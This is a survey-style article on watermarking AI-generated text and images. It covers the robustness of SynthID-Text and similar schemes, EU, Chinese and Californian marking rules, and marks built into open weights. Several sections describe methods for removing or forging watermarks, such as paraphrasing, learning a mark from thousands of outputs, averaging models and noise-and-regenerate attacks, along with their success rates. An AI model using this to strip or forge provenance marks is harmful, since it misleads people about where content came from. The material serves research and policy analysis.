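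| Change to the text | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Synonyms, at a setting of 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 89.5% | 23% | 0.84 |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% | 0.82 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.71 |

The F1 scores overstate the watermark's robustness. When half the texts are marked, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so 0.71 is barely an improvement. The detector also wrongly flagged 23% of human writing, and no school or newsroom could use it at that rate. At an acceptable false-positive rate, it would have found far fewer of the paraphrased texts.

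Han and colleagues also had a favorable starting point, detecting every unaltered passage at 200 tokens, while Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% at that length. Han's team used a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to continue extracts from web pages. Such a model is probably less sure of its next word than one trained to answer questions, which commercial chatbots more closely resemble.

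Jovanović and colleagues ran a harder test, using passages of about 1,000 tokens and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. They counted an attack as successful only if the paraphrase kept the meaning. Ordinary paraphrasing removed the SynthID-Text mark more than 90% of the time, but removed the marks of two favoured-list schemes only 2% and 26% of the time. When the attacker had first studied thousands of marked responses, the success rates against those two schemes rose to 90% and 85%, and the rate against SynthID-Text rose to nearly 100%.

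They attribute most of the gap to the length of text that SynthID-Text uses to compute each value. With a window of *c* preceding tokens, a token keeps its original value only if it and the *c* tokens before it are unchanged. If a rewrite changes a random share *f* of the tokens, the share that keep their values is

(1 − *f*)^(*c* + 1).

If an attacker changes 20% of the tokens, 64% keep their values with a one-token window but only 33% with a four-token window. The passage with 140 favoured tokens would then have a *z* of about 3.6 with the one-token window and 1.9 with the four-token window.

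The same formula suggests that fewer than 70% of the words changed in the synonym test in the table. If 70% had changed, a four-token window would have left less than 1% of the values intact, and the detector could hardly have found 82% of the texts. Han and colleagues let a language model pick the best-fitting word, so it probably put the original word back in many places.

### Learning a mark in order to forge it

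A long window does help against forgery. In this attack, someone collects many marked responses through ordinary use of the system, learns which word sequences occur unusually often, and uses a different model to write new text that imitates the pattern. A forged watermark could make a threat or propaganda look like the work of a particular company's AI.

Jovanović and colleagues gave their forger 30,000 responses. A forgery counted as a success if it read well and triggered a watermark detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Against favoured-list schemes, the forger succeeded more than 80% of the time. Lengthening the window cut that rate to 15%, adding the tournament cut it to 9%, and switching the mark off wherever a sequence of words repeats, as SynthID-Text does, cut it to 4%.

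With 90,000 responses, the attack's success rate went back up to 15%, so an attacker who collected more could probably do better. A trained detector held the rate to 5%, since it checks for patterns typical of a particular model as well as the key. The forgeries also left statistical traces that other software could detect, more reliably in longer texts. The results suggest that forging SynthID-Text's mark is possible but slow and expensive, while removing it is cheap.

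Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, found a weakness in the plain average score, which counts every round of the tournament equally. Each round leaves less choice for the next, so values from late rounds are close to 0.5, as in ordinary text, and dilute the signal from early ones. Omidi and colleagues proved that extra rounds weaken the average, and used this to build an attack that needs no access to the system's internal files. They report that the attack breaks SynthID-Text completely. The proof concerns the plain average, so a company could respond by changing how its detector weighs the rounds, without changing the text it has already marked.

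### Marking the meaning instead of the words

Several groups have tried to tie the watermark to features of the text that survive paraphrasing. Han and colleagues' SynGuard adds a second signal to SynthID-Text, based on the meaning of the preceding text. Under the paraphrase in the table above, the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged fell from 23% to 5% and F1 rose to 0.92. Generation took about twice as long as with SynthID-Text alone, which would be expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day. The added signal also pushes the model towards certain words, so SynGuard loses SynthID-Text's guarantee that single responses stay unchanged.

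*DualGuard* (2025) describes a scheme that aims to resist paraphrase, detect forgeries and trace their origin. Its detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one at least 95% of the time after GPT-4.1 rephrased the marked text or translated it into Chinese and back. *AliMark* (2026) improves a family of methods that mark whole sentences, so that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the mark in place. Each scheme's designers mostly tested it against standard attacks, not against someone who knew the scheme and wanted to defeat it. Mathematicians have also proved that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality.

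### Matching text against the provider's records

A company can also identify text from its models without a watermark, by searching its own records. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers store everything their models write and compare a suspect text with the stored outputs by meaning. A paraphrase keeps most of the original's meaning, so the search should still match the two. In a test with a database of 15 million outputs, the search recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly matched 1% of human-written ones.

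Checking text against a store of the company's past outputs resists paraphrase much better than a word-by-word mark does. It also works on code and short factual answers, at least when the wording is distinctive. But two people answering the same exam question say much the same thing. As the store grows from millions of outputs to billions, more human essays will resemble something in it, so the company would have to require closer matches and would then miss more paraphrases.

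An attacker can also prepare for log matching by asking for an essay in pieces and combining them, so that no single output resembles the result. Because the log can include what the user typed, it can show fairly easily whether Claude wrote a text or only edited it, which the watermark can't. Including that input also makes the log far more sensitive than a list of keys. A provider that deletes conversations to protect its customers can no longer match them, and anyone who breaks into the log can read everything it holds.

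## What proofs show about removing watermarks, from 2023

A successful attack on one watermark doesn't show whether a better design would hold. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker with certain abilities can remove any watermark, including those not yet invented. Researchers have since argued about whether real attackers have those abilities, and others have proved that some watermarks survive particular kinds of edit.

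### The impossibility argument

Zhang and colleagues' proof concerns strong watermarks, which they define as those that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as a limited number of altered words.

An attack can succeed without preserving the original text. A student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the quality of answer *y* to prompt *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker starts with a marked answer *y* and succeeds by finding an answer *y*′ that the detector doesn't flag, with *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

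The attacker must be able to judge the quality *Q* of any answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an essay is no harder than writing one, so a model that can write a good essay should also be able to grade one. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without proof.

The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time. For instance, the attacker can blank out a few words and have a small language model fill them in. A long series of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one.

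The attack makes one change at a time and undoes it if the result is worse than the original essay. This is like shuffling cards. After one or two shuffles someone could still guess the original order, but after enough of them no trace of it remains. Mathematicians call the number of steps needed the mixing time.

Once the walk has mixed, the essay no longer depends on the attacker's starting text, so it doesn't depend on the secret key either. A usable detector rarely flags text unrelated to its key, because otherwise it would often flag honest writers' work. If its false-positive rate is *F*, it flags the final essay with probability at most about *F*, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works.

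The theorem puts the attacker's chance of success at about

(1 − *F*) / 2,

which is 49.5% for a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of attempted changes is proportional to *t*/*p*, where *t* is the mixing time and *p* is the chance that a change preserves quality. The chance is halved because the theorem assumes that the walk works only from marked answers of at least median quality. If it also works from poorer ones, the chance of success approaches 1 − *F*, or 99%.

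Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the walk is fast, and the theorem gives no figure for *t*. They also don't claim that the final essay means the same as the original. They accept that weak watermarks are possible and useful, for example to keep AI text out of training data or to stop people who make little effort. The argument doesn't apply to a question with only one good answer, but a model can't hide a watermark in that answer anyway.

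They tried the attack on 200-token news articles from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A smaller model made the changes, and a scoring model and GPT-3.5 judged them. The average *z* for the favoured-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual threshold of 4, and the averages for two other text watermarks also fell below 1.645. GPT-4 then compared the articles before and after, scoring +1 if it strongly preferred the new version and −1 if it strongly preferred the old. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, so quality fell only slightly. The smaller model could not have written such articles alone, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked article to the smaller model's own attempt in all 40 comparisons.

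### A test of the premises

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether attackers have the abilities that the theorem assumes. To see whether a walk forgets its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result had come from. If the walk had forgotten its starting point, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the rest.

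The walks therefore fell far short of the mixing time, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But a text can lose its watermark and still keep its plot or order of argument. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed one watermark 75% of the time, though the origin of the texts was still recognisable.

To test automatic judges, people compared 795 edited texts with the originals. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77% against their verdicts. This is an F1 score, which balances the two kinds of mistake, though the paper's summary calls it accuracy. Harel-Canada and colleagues put the error rate at about one edit in five. These errors add up over a long series of edits, because a bad edit stays in the text once the judge approves it. GPT-4o was too expensive for such long attacks, so they used a cheaper judge that scored 70%.

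These attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. Ten volunteers then reviewed samples of the successes and judged about 60% of them worse than the original, which cut the success rate to 10%. The table shows which type of edit worked best against each watermark after that review.

| Watermark | Best type of edit | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (marks only words where the model had a real choice) | Repeated rewriting of the whole text | 45% | 18% |
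| SIR (picks favoured words by the meaning of the preceding text) | One sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Favoured list from 2023 | Six tokens at a time | 32% | 23% |
| Average of all 21 combinations | | 26% | 10% |

The 10% average includes methods that a determined adversary would soon drop, such as swapping single words. With the best type of edit for each watermark, the average is about 30%. That figure somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because the best types were chosen after the results were known, from at most 20 reviewed texts each.

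Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can always turn one good answer into another without passing through bad ones. Suppose a request for a story could be answered well with either *Star Wars* or *The Lord of the Rings*. The versions halfway between them would probably be muddled, and a strict judge would reject them. This is a serious problem for the theorem, which needs a path between any two good answers. It matters less to an attacker, who needs to reach only one good answer without a watermark and can make larger changes to get there.

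### Rewriting in one step

The 2025 study is evidence against a slow walk guided by an unreliable judge, but a good rewriter may not need the walk. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five removal methods on six text watermarks. They counted an attack as a success only if the detector stopped finding the mark and an automatic judge gave the new text at least 3 points. Having a language model rewrite the whole passage was the best method on average against every watermark on continuations of web text. It beat a guided search that, like the walk, proposes changes and keeps the better ones. The table gives the results for the favoured-list watermark.

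| Model that wrote the marked text | Full rewrite: mark removed | Full rewrite: removed and quality accepted | Guided search: mark removed | Guided search: removed and quality accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 67% | 57% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 88% | 72% | 62% | 26% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 82% | 78% | 81% | 39% |

No human raters checked the quality. If people rejected 60% of these successes, as they did in the 2025 study, the full rewrite would still work between 23% and 31% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because errors have less chance to build up in a single rewrite than over hundreds of small changes. A single rewrite also takes much less time. One method in the 2025 study took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

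Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might one day judge edits well enough to make the walk practical. Their judges date from early 2025 or before, and today's models are much more capable. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that attackers no longer depend on a judge at every step, though the team didn't measure how much judges have improved. The 2025 study is therefore a weak reason to expect text watermarks to withstand a determined adversary in 2026. Anyone with an unmarked model as good as the marked one can also ask it for a new essay.

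### Averaging several marked models

An attacker can also counter watermarks while the text is being written, by combining several models. In *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities that several models give to each possible next token, then pick a token from the result. Each company's key raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, so the changes tend to cancel. If one watermark raises the probability of "overcast" from 60% to 84%, a second lowers it to 36% and a third leaves it unchanged, the average is still 60%.

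Wu and colleagues proved that with *N* models, the random part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. A small remainder depends on how strong the watermarks are. They assumed that the companies' keys are independent, that each watermark is mild, that the watermarks don't favour any token on average, and that the models are variations on one shared set of probabilities.

In tests with three models of about 8 billion parameters, *z* fell from between 5 and 300 to below 2. Detectors designed for finished text found fewer than half of the passages at a 5% false-positive rate. A detector that found 40% at that rate would still do far better than chance, so Wu and colleagues' description of such marks as statistically undetectable is too strong.

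The attacker needs each model's full list of probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show, so the method mainly suits people who run the models themselves. The method also failed when all three models shared one coordinated watermark. Competing companies would have to agree on such a watermark, and a leak of the shared key from any one of them could compromise it for all.

### Adding noise to a picture and regenerating it

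Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that invisible watermarks can be removed from pictures without a judge or a long walk. Their attack buries the watermark by adding random noise to the marked picture, or to a model's compressed description of it. An image model then cleans up the noise and redraws a plausible picture without the watermark.

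The proof treats a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. An invisible watermark moves that point by a distance of at most Δ. The attack adds noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. If it works on a compressed description, the mark's size there is at most *L*Δ, where *L* measures how much the description shrinks or enlarges the mark. Detecting the watermark is then as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on *L*Δ/σ, each with a standard deviation of 1. Cleaning up the picture can't restore information that the noise destroyed. So at a false-positive rate of *F*, any detector misses at least this share of marked pictures:

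Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *F*) − *L*Δ/σ).

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *z*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Noise (σ) | Most marked pictures that any detector can find |
|---|---|
| A quarter of *L*Δ | 95% |
| Half of *L*Δ | 37% |
| Equal to *L*Δ | 9% |
| Twice *L*Δ | 3% |

Even a detector that has the original picture can't do better. But the guarantee can require a lot of noise, because Δ measures the change to the whole picture while σ is the noise in each value. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If a mark shifts each by 2.5 brightness levels, Δ is 2.5 × √786,432, or about 2,200 levels. Noise that strong, added directly to the pixels, would destroy a picture whose values run from 0 to 255. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the compressed description shrinks the mark a great deal, and *L* varies from picture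 to picture. The evidence that the attack works without too much damage to the picture comes mainly from experiments.

A second theorem covers the quality of the restored picture. If an image model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture to within a certain distance of the original, it can restore a noisy copy of the marked picture just as closely, though with a higher chance of failure. The result can't be better than what the model can restore, and more noise leaves more of the picture for the model to fill in.

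Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures. It removed more than 99% of the marks from three of four schemes. For RivaGAN, one of the three, it removed 98% of marks while keeping the typical difference from the original below about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Versions of the attack that used compression networks blurred the pictures somewhat. The fourth scheme, StegaStamp, resisted until the attackers added a lot of noise. Its mark typically changes a pixel by about 10 levels, compared with 2 or 3 for the others, and a larger mark takes more noise to remove.

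*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* notes that a regeneration system also won a watermark-removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. But the proof doesn't apply to watermarks that change the whole composition of a picture, such as Tree-Ring, because these don't keep Δ small. This probably explains why Zhao and colleagues' tool, WatermarkAttacker, removed almost no PRC marks in the tests of removal traces.

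### Undetectable watermarks and the edits they survive

A watermark is undetectable, in the cryptographic sense, if nobody without the key can distinguish marked output from ordinary output in a realistic amount of time, however many samples they collect. This is stricter than requiring the probabilities of each single answer to stay unchanged. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that neither Aaronson's scheme nor the favoured list is undetectable in this sense. If a watermark is undetectable, no practical measurement can find a loss of quality, which would answer the complaint that watermarks make code worse.

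Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built an undetectable watermark that also survives considerable damage. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits are wrong. Christ and Gunn designed codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. In their watermark, a new codeword for each answer replaces the random bits that a language model uses to choose words.

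Suppose, for simplicity, that a model writes one bit at a time and gives "1" a 90% chance. If the next bit of the codeword is 1, the software writes 1. If it is 0, the software writes 1 with 80% probability. Half the codeword's bits are 1, so the chance of writing 1 is still 90%. The written bit matches the codeword 60% of the time, compared with 100% if the model had no preference between 0 and 1. The finished text is in effect a damaged copy of the codeword, which the detector can recognise with the key.

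The detector provably still works after someone crops the text, replaces a random share of it below one half, or deletes a random share at any fixed rate below 100%, as long as enough text is left. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that finding a hidden pattern in bits is hard when some of the bits are wrong. It also requires the damage to be random, so it doesn't cover paraphrasing, where the word changes aren't random.

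*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) removes the need for edits to be random. Its watermark survives only a small number of edits, but someone who knows the secret key can choose them. None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues, because their attacker may make as many changes as the walk requires. These watermarks are weak in Zhang and colleagues' sense, with an exact statement of what they withstand.

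### Marks that anyone can check

These schemes can keep the detector's key secret. But for anyone to check a mark without asking the company, the checking software has to be public. Attackers could then test against it as freely as owners of SDMI players would have been able to.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) look for an image watermark that anyone can check, that nobody can forge, and that survives ordinary handling. C2PA's signed records meet the first two aims, and watermarks such as SynthID meet the third. The aims are hard to combine because a digital signature must fail if anything in the image changes, while a robust watermark must still be detectable after cropping or recompression.

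Their simplest scheme gives up robustness. Software ignores the lowest bit of every colour value, signs the rest of the picture, and writes the signature into those lowest bits. No value changes by more than one level, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but recompressing the picture scrambles it.

Fairoze and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, designed a scheme that signs a fingerprint of the picture instead of the exact picture, because the fingerprint stays nearly the same after ordinary edits. The software hides the fingerprint and signature in the picture with a conventional watermark. Anyone can check a picture by reading out both, verifying the signature, and seeing whether the fingerprint matches a new one computed from the picture. The researchers proved that the scheme works if its parts do.

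The fingerprint is the part that fails, because the software that computes it is public. An attacker can calculate small changes that give a different picture a matching fingerprint, then hide the genuine signature in that picture. Fairoze and colleagues tested how well existing software tells altered copies of a picture from different pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best programs scored 0.986 without an attack. After an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 4 levels out of 255, it scored 0.057, so it almost always rated the different picture as the closer match.

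Fitting the signature into the watermark is a smaller problem. A compact signature at the usual security level takes at least 384 bits, and one public watermark that Fairoze and colleagues considered holds at most about 200. The watermark could instead carry an ID number that points to a database, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline. The design also isn't meant to stop deliberate removal, and the researchers know of no scheme that stops it once the attacker has the detector.

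For text, a digital signature hidden inside a pseudorandom code gives a watermark that anyone can check and nobody can forge. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) proves this for an idealised model that gives every token the same probability, but the guarantee doesn't cover edited text.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, reconcile the two aims by redefining forgery. Under their definition, a text should pass if it is close to something the model wrote, and a forgery is a text that passes without being close to any such output. They built the first undetectable watermark that provably meets this standard, including a version that anyone can check. A text counts as close if it differs from the output only by a limited number of replaced symbols, so the proof doesn't cover paraphrase, insertions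 or deletions.

Under that definition, someone can change "safe" to "unsafe" in a chatbot's advice and the text will still pass as the company's. Lin and colleagues therefore designed the detector to reconstruct the model's original passage, so a reader can compare the two and find the changed word.

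## Marking required by law, from 2024, and the generators it misses

Adversaries don't need to attack a watermark or signed record if the generator never added one. Most AI companies used to decide for themselves whether to mark their output. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, limited that choice with a marking rule that took effect on 2 August 2026. The rule binds companies that supply generators but does little about someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

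### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. Under Article 50(2), providers must give synthetic sound, images, video and text a machine-readable mark and make sure others can detect it. According to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the rule exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's material. It also exempts systems the law authorises for investigating or preventing crime.

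Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, sound or video that resembles real people, places or events and that someone would wrongly take for authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. For obvious satire, fiction or art, a discreet notice is enough. An audio deepfake can't display an icon, so the code of practice calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the start.

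The deadlines differ because a July 2026 amendment gave providers more time for systems they had already launched. The extension did not apply to deployers, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

| Who or what | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks | Launch |
| Providers of older systems | Machine-readable marks | 2 December 2026 |
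| Deployers | Visible or audible disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Content made before 2 August 2026 | None | Not applicable |

The last row, from Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, means that years of synthetic pictures can lawfully stay in circulation without marks.

A provider that breaks the marking rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faegre Drinker, 2026). 凤凰网科技 corrects Chinese reports that put the maximum at 7%, the rate for practices the Act prohibits. National authorities enforce the rule, and few were ready. Poland's office, the first in the EU to be fully set up according to the same report, began work on 28 October 2026. It can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines.

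Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act covers companies outside the EU if people use the output inside it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army that makes fake videos has no duty under the Act to mark them.

### Two layers of marking

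Article 50 does not specify a technique. The details are in the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the board of member states' representatives have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Other companies have to convince national authorities, one by one, that their own methods are good enough.

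For sound, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the code requires at least a signed, time-stamped record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. The watermark is for copies, such as screenshots, that have lost the record. Text outside such files needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark.

A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works as well as two. The code also accepts a single technique for a closed product, mainly an instructional one, that stops its output from leaving the device.

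A file's watermark and provenance record can contradict each other. If someone uses a camera that signs its photos to photograph a watermarked AI picture on a screen, the new file has a valid camera record and may still contain the AI watermark. The code requires detection tools to show, where feasible, which technique produced a result, so an expert could at least notice the conflict.

Signatories must also try to preserve the metadata on files that users upload, and their terms of use must forbid tampering with it. They may not sell or promote tools for getting around the marks. This ban applies only to signatories, and the people who published removers for Claude's watermark in August had little reason to sign.

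### The code's four tests

The Act requires marking methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The code applies these requirements to all of a company's marking methods together, so a provenance record that a screenshot removes is acceptable if the watermark survives.

Effectiveness means that people can get a detection result and understand it. The code sets no numerical target for this and lets companies decide whether to test their tools on a panel of users. Reliability means distinguishing the company's output from other material in unaltered files. Companies must measure their error rates on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects, including content their systems did not make.

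The robustness test matters most against a determined adversary. It covers both changes from ordinary use and deliberate attacks.

| Type of change | What the code names |
|---|---|
| Changes to values in place | Adding or removing noise, filtering, recompression, screenshots and screen recordings, voice enhancement, swapping words, look-alike characters from other alphabets, new file formats |
| Changes to position or timing | Mirroring, cropping, resizing, rotation, new proportions, pitch shifting, time stretching, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translation there and back |
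| Passing through the physical world | Printing and scanning, playing sound aloud and recording it, filming a screen |
| Malicious behaviour | Copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks |

Under the code, the first three rows count as typical processing and face stricter requirements than the last. Some of these changes have defeated watermarks before. In 2000, Felten's group defeated two of the music industry's marks with small changes of pitch and speed. The list also includes paraphrasing, which Jovanović and colleagues used to remove SynthID-Text's mark from more than 90% of long passages. A text watermark that fully met this part of the code would be better than any in commercial use. Companies can comply without one because the code requires robustness only "to the extent technically feasible" and in line with the state of the art.

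To test robustness against malicious behaviour, each company picks the attacks it considers plausible. The code measures robustness by whether the system can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether it can tell if somebody has altered the mark to misrepresent where the content came from. This measure suits forgery better than removal, since a picture that has been through MarkNull has no readable mark left to verify. Companies must also use the same error rates as in the reliability test, so a company that tried a regeneration attack on its own watermark would have to record how many marks the attack removed. But the code sets no minimum score. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, companies use their own, and inviting outside attackers is optional.

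Interoperability is the least developed of the four. Signed metadata has an established standard, but each company's watermark needs its own detector. Suppose a fact-checker has to run 20 detectors on every file, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked file is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%,

which is 20 times the rate of a single detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can agree on a common way to send queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. Any other method that works as well is also acceptable.

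The signpost would save the most computing, but it would also help attackers. Bulychev and colleagues had to train a classifier to identify which scheme had marked a picture before they could overwrite the mark, and a signpost would make that step unnecessary. The code calls for safeguards against misuse but doesn't specify any. On 2 December 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported that the EU-wide technical standard for marking was still being drafted.

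### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata, but they only encourage watermarks. A picture can therefore lose its hidden label when it is recompressed or screenshotted. China also requires online platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata, and to label a file as suspected AI content if they find other traces of generation. The EU's Article 50 does not require platforms to do either. Chinese users can ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for it, and the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

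California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, though not in text, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The legislature later moved the starting date to 2 August 2026. It also barred sites that host models for download from knowingly offering generators that leave out the disclosure, starting in January 2027. This rule is aimed at open-weight models, which the EU's code barely covers, but it can't affect copies that people already have.

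### Who marks

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and new companies, according to the European Commission (2026). A later version of the list had 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labels, and many had signed both.

The total is a poor measure of how much AI output carries a mark. Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona signed the marking section, and each counts the same as Google or OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs have also signed, so most of the large Western chatbots are covered.

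Several makers of well-known generators were missing from that list, including Midjourney, Stability AI, the voice company ElevenLabs, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Adobe, which helped start the main effort to promote signed records, was also missing, as was Nvidia, which uses Google's watermark. Any of these companies that supplies a generator in the EU still has to obey Article 50.

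Google's SynthID is the most widely shared watermark. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports a total about 18 times Google's figure from a year earlier. The earlier figure counted video frames. If the new one does too, a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second adds 240 to the total, and the number of separate works is much smaller than the total.

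Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, when it covered Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models would follow soon. Agreements like these may help fact-checkers sooner than the code does, because one query covers several companies. They also make the shared watermark a more valuable target, because a tool that removes it works on the output of every company that uses it.

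### Leaving the mark out

An open-weight model consists of weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a program that runs them. In most marking schemes the program adds the mark, so anyone running the model can change the program to omit it. The code published with Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, watermarked each finished picture in a separate step, which a user could skip by deleting one line.

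Text watermarks are no harder to avoid. A user who runs the model with ordinary random sampling instead of SynthID-Text's tournament gets unwatermarked text. Using ordinary random starting noise likewise avoids image watermarks that are placed in that noise. None of this requires an attack or a detector, or reduces quality.

The Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 50. Under the Act, a model on its own is not a system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 does not cover general-purpose models, and their makers are only encouraged to build in marking. A company that turns downloaded weights into a public app must therefore mark the app's output, but the developer who published the weights is not required to make that easy.

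The Act's treatment of people who run the weights privately is less clear. Its labelling duties for deployers don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. But its definition of a provider includes those who put a system into service for their own use, so a business that assembles its own generator may well have to mark its output. That duty is difficult to enforce against a company whose output nobody has traced, and practically impossible to enforce against an anonymous person with a home computer.

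The code makes two further allowances. A signatory that releases a system under an open-source licence only has to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata. Signatories also don't have to protect their signing keys where a system runs on the user's own machine and secure handling isn't possible. The second allowance is hard to avoid, but a user who can read a key can also copy it, and could then put that product's signature on anything.

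In late 2026 the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. The gap hardly matters for deception, because a fake picture as good as last spring's best will still convince most people who scroll past it. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't recall those copies or add a mark to them.

### Marks built into the weights

Researchers have tried to put the mark in the model itself, so that deleting a line of code doesn't remove it. Stable Signature, which Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues presented in 2023, does this by retraining an image generator's decoder, the part that produces the final pixels. The detector found more than 90% of marks in images cropped to a tenth of the original picture, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

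But the decoder is a separate part, so a user who has an unmarked decoder that fits the same model can swap it in. Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that a user can also remove the watermark by retraining the marked decoder, without visibly degrading the images.

For text, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models on watermarked text until they produced the watermark on their own, using ordinary random sampling. The models lost the watermark after further training on normal text. This is a serious weakness because people routinely retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and would remove the watermark without meaning to.

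*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, describes a watermark that adds small random amounts to numbers in the model's final layer, making each token slightly more or less likely. The detector uses these amounts to check whether a text favours the tokens that became more likely. The team proved that, under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows, nobody can remove the mark without damaging the model. In their experiments, random changes to the weights cut detection to 50% only once the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

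Random damage is a crude attack, and the proof doesn't help if the attacker also has an unmarked version of the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing methods against changes that users make for ordinary reasons, such as retraining a model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on a smaller computer. They concluded that none of the methods was durable. A mark in the weights may still catch people who download a model and use it unchanged, which makes it more reliable than a watermark added by a line of code that users can delete.

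### What a clean result is worth

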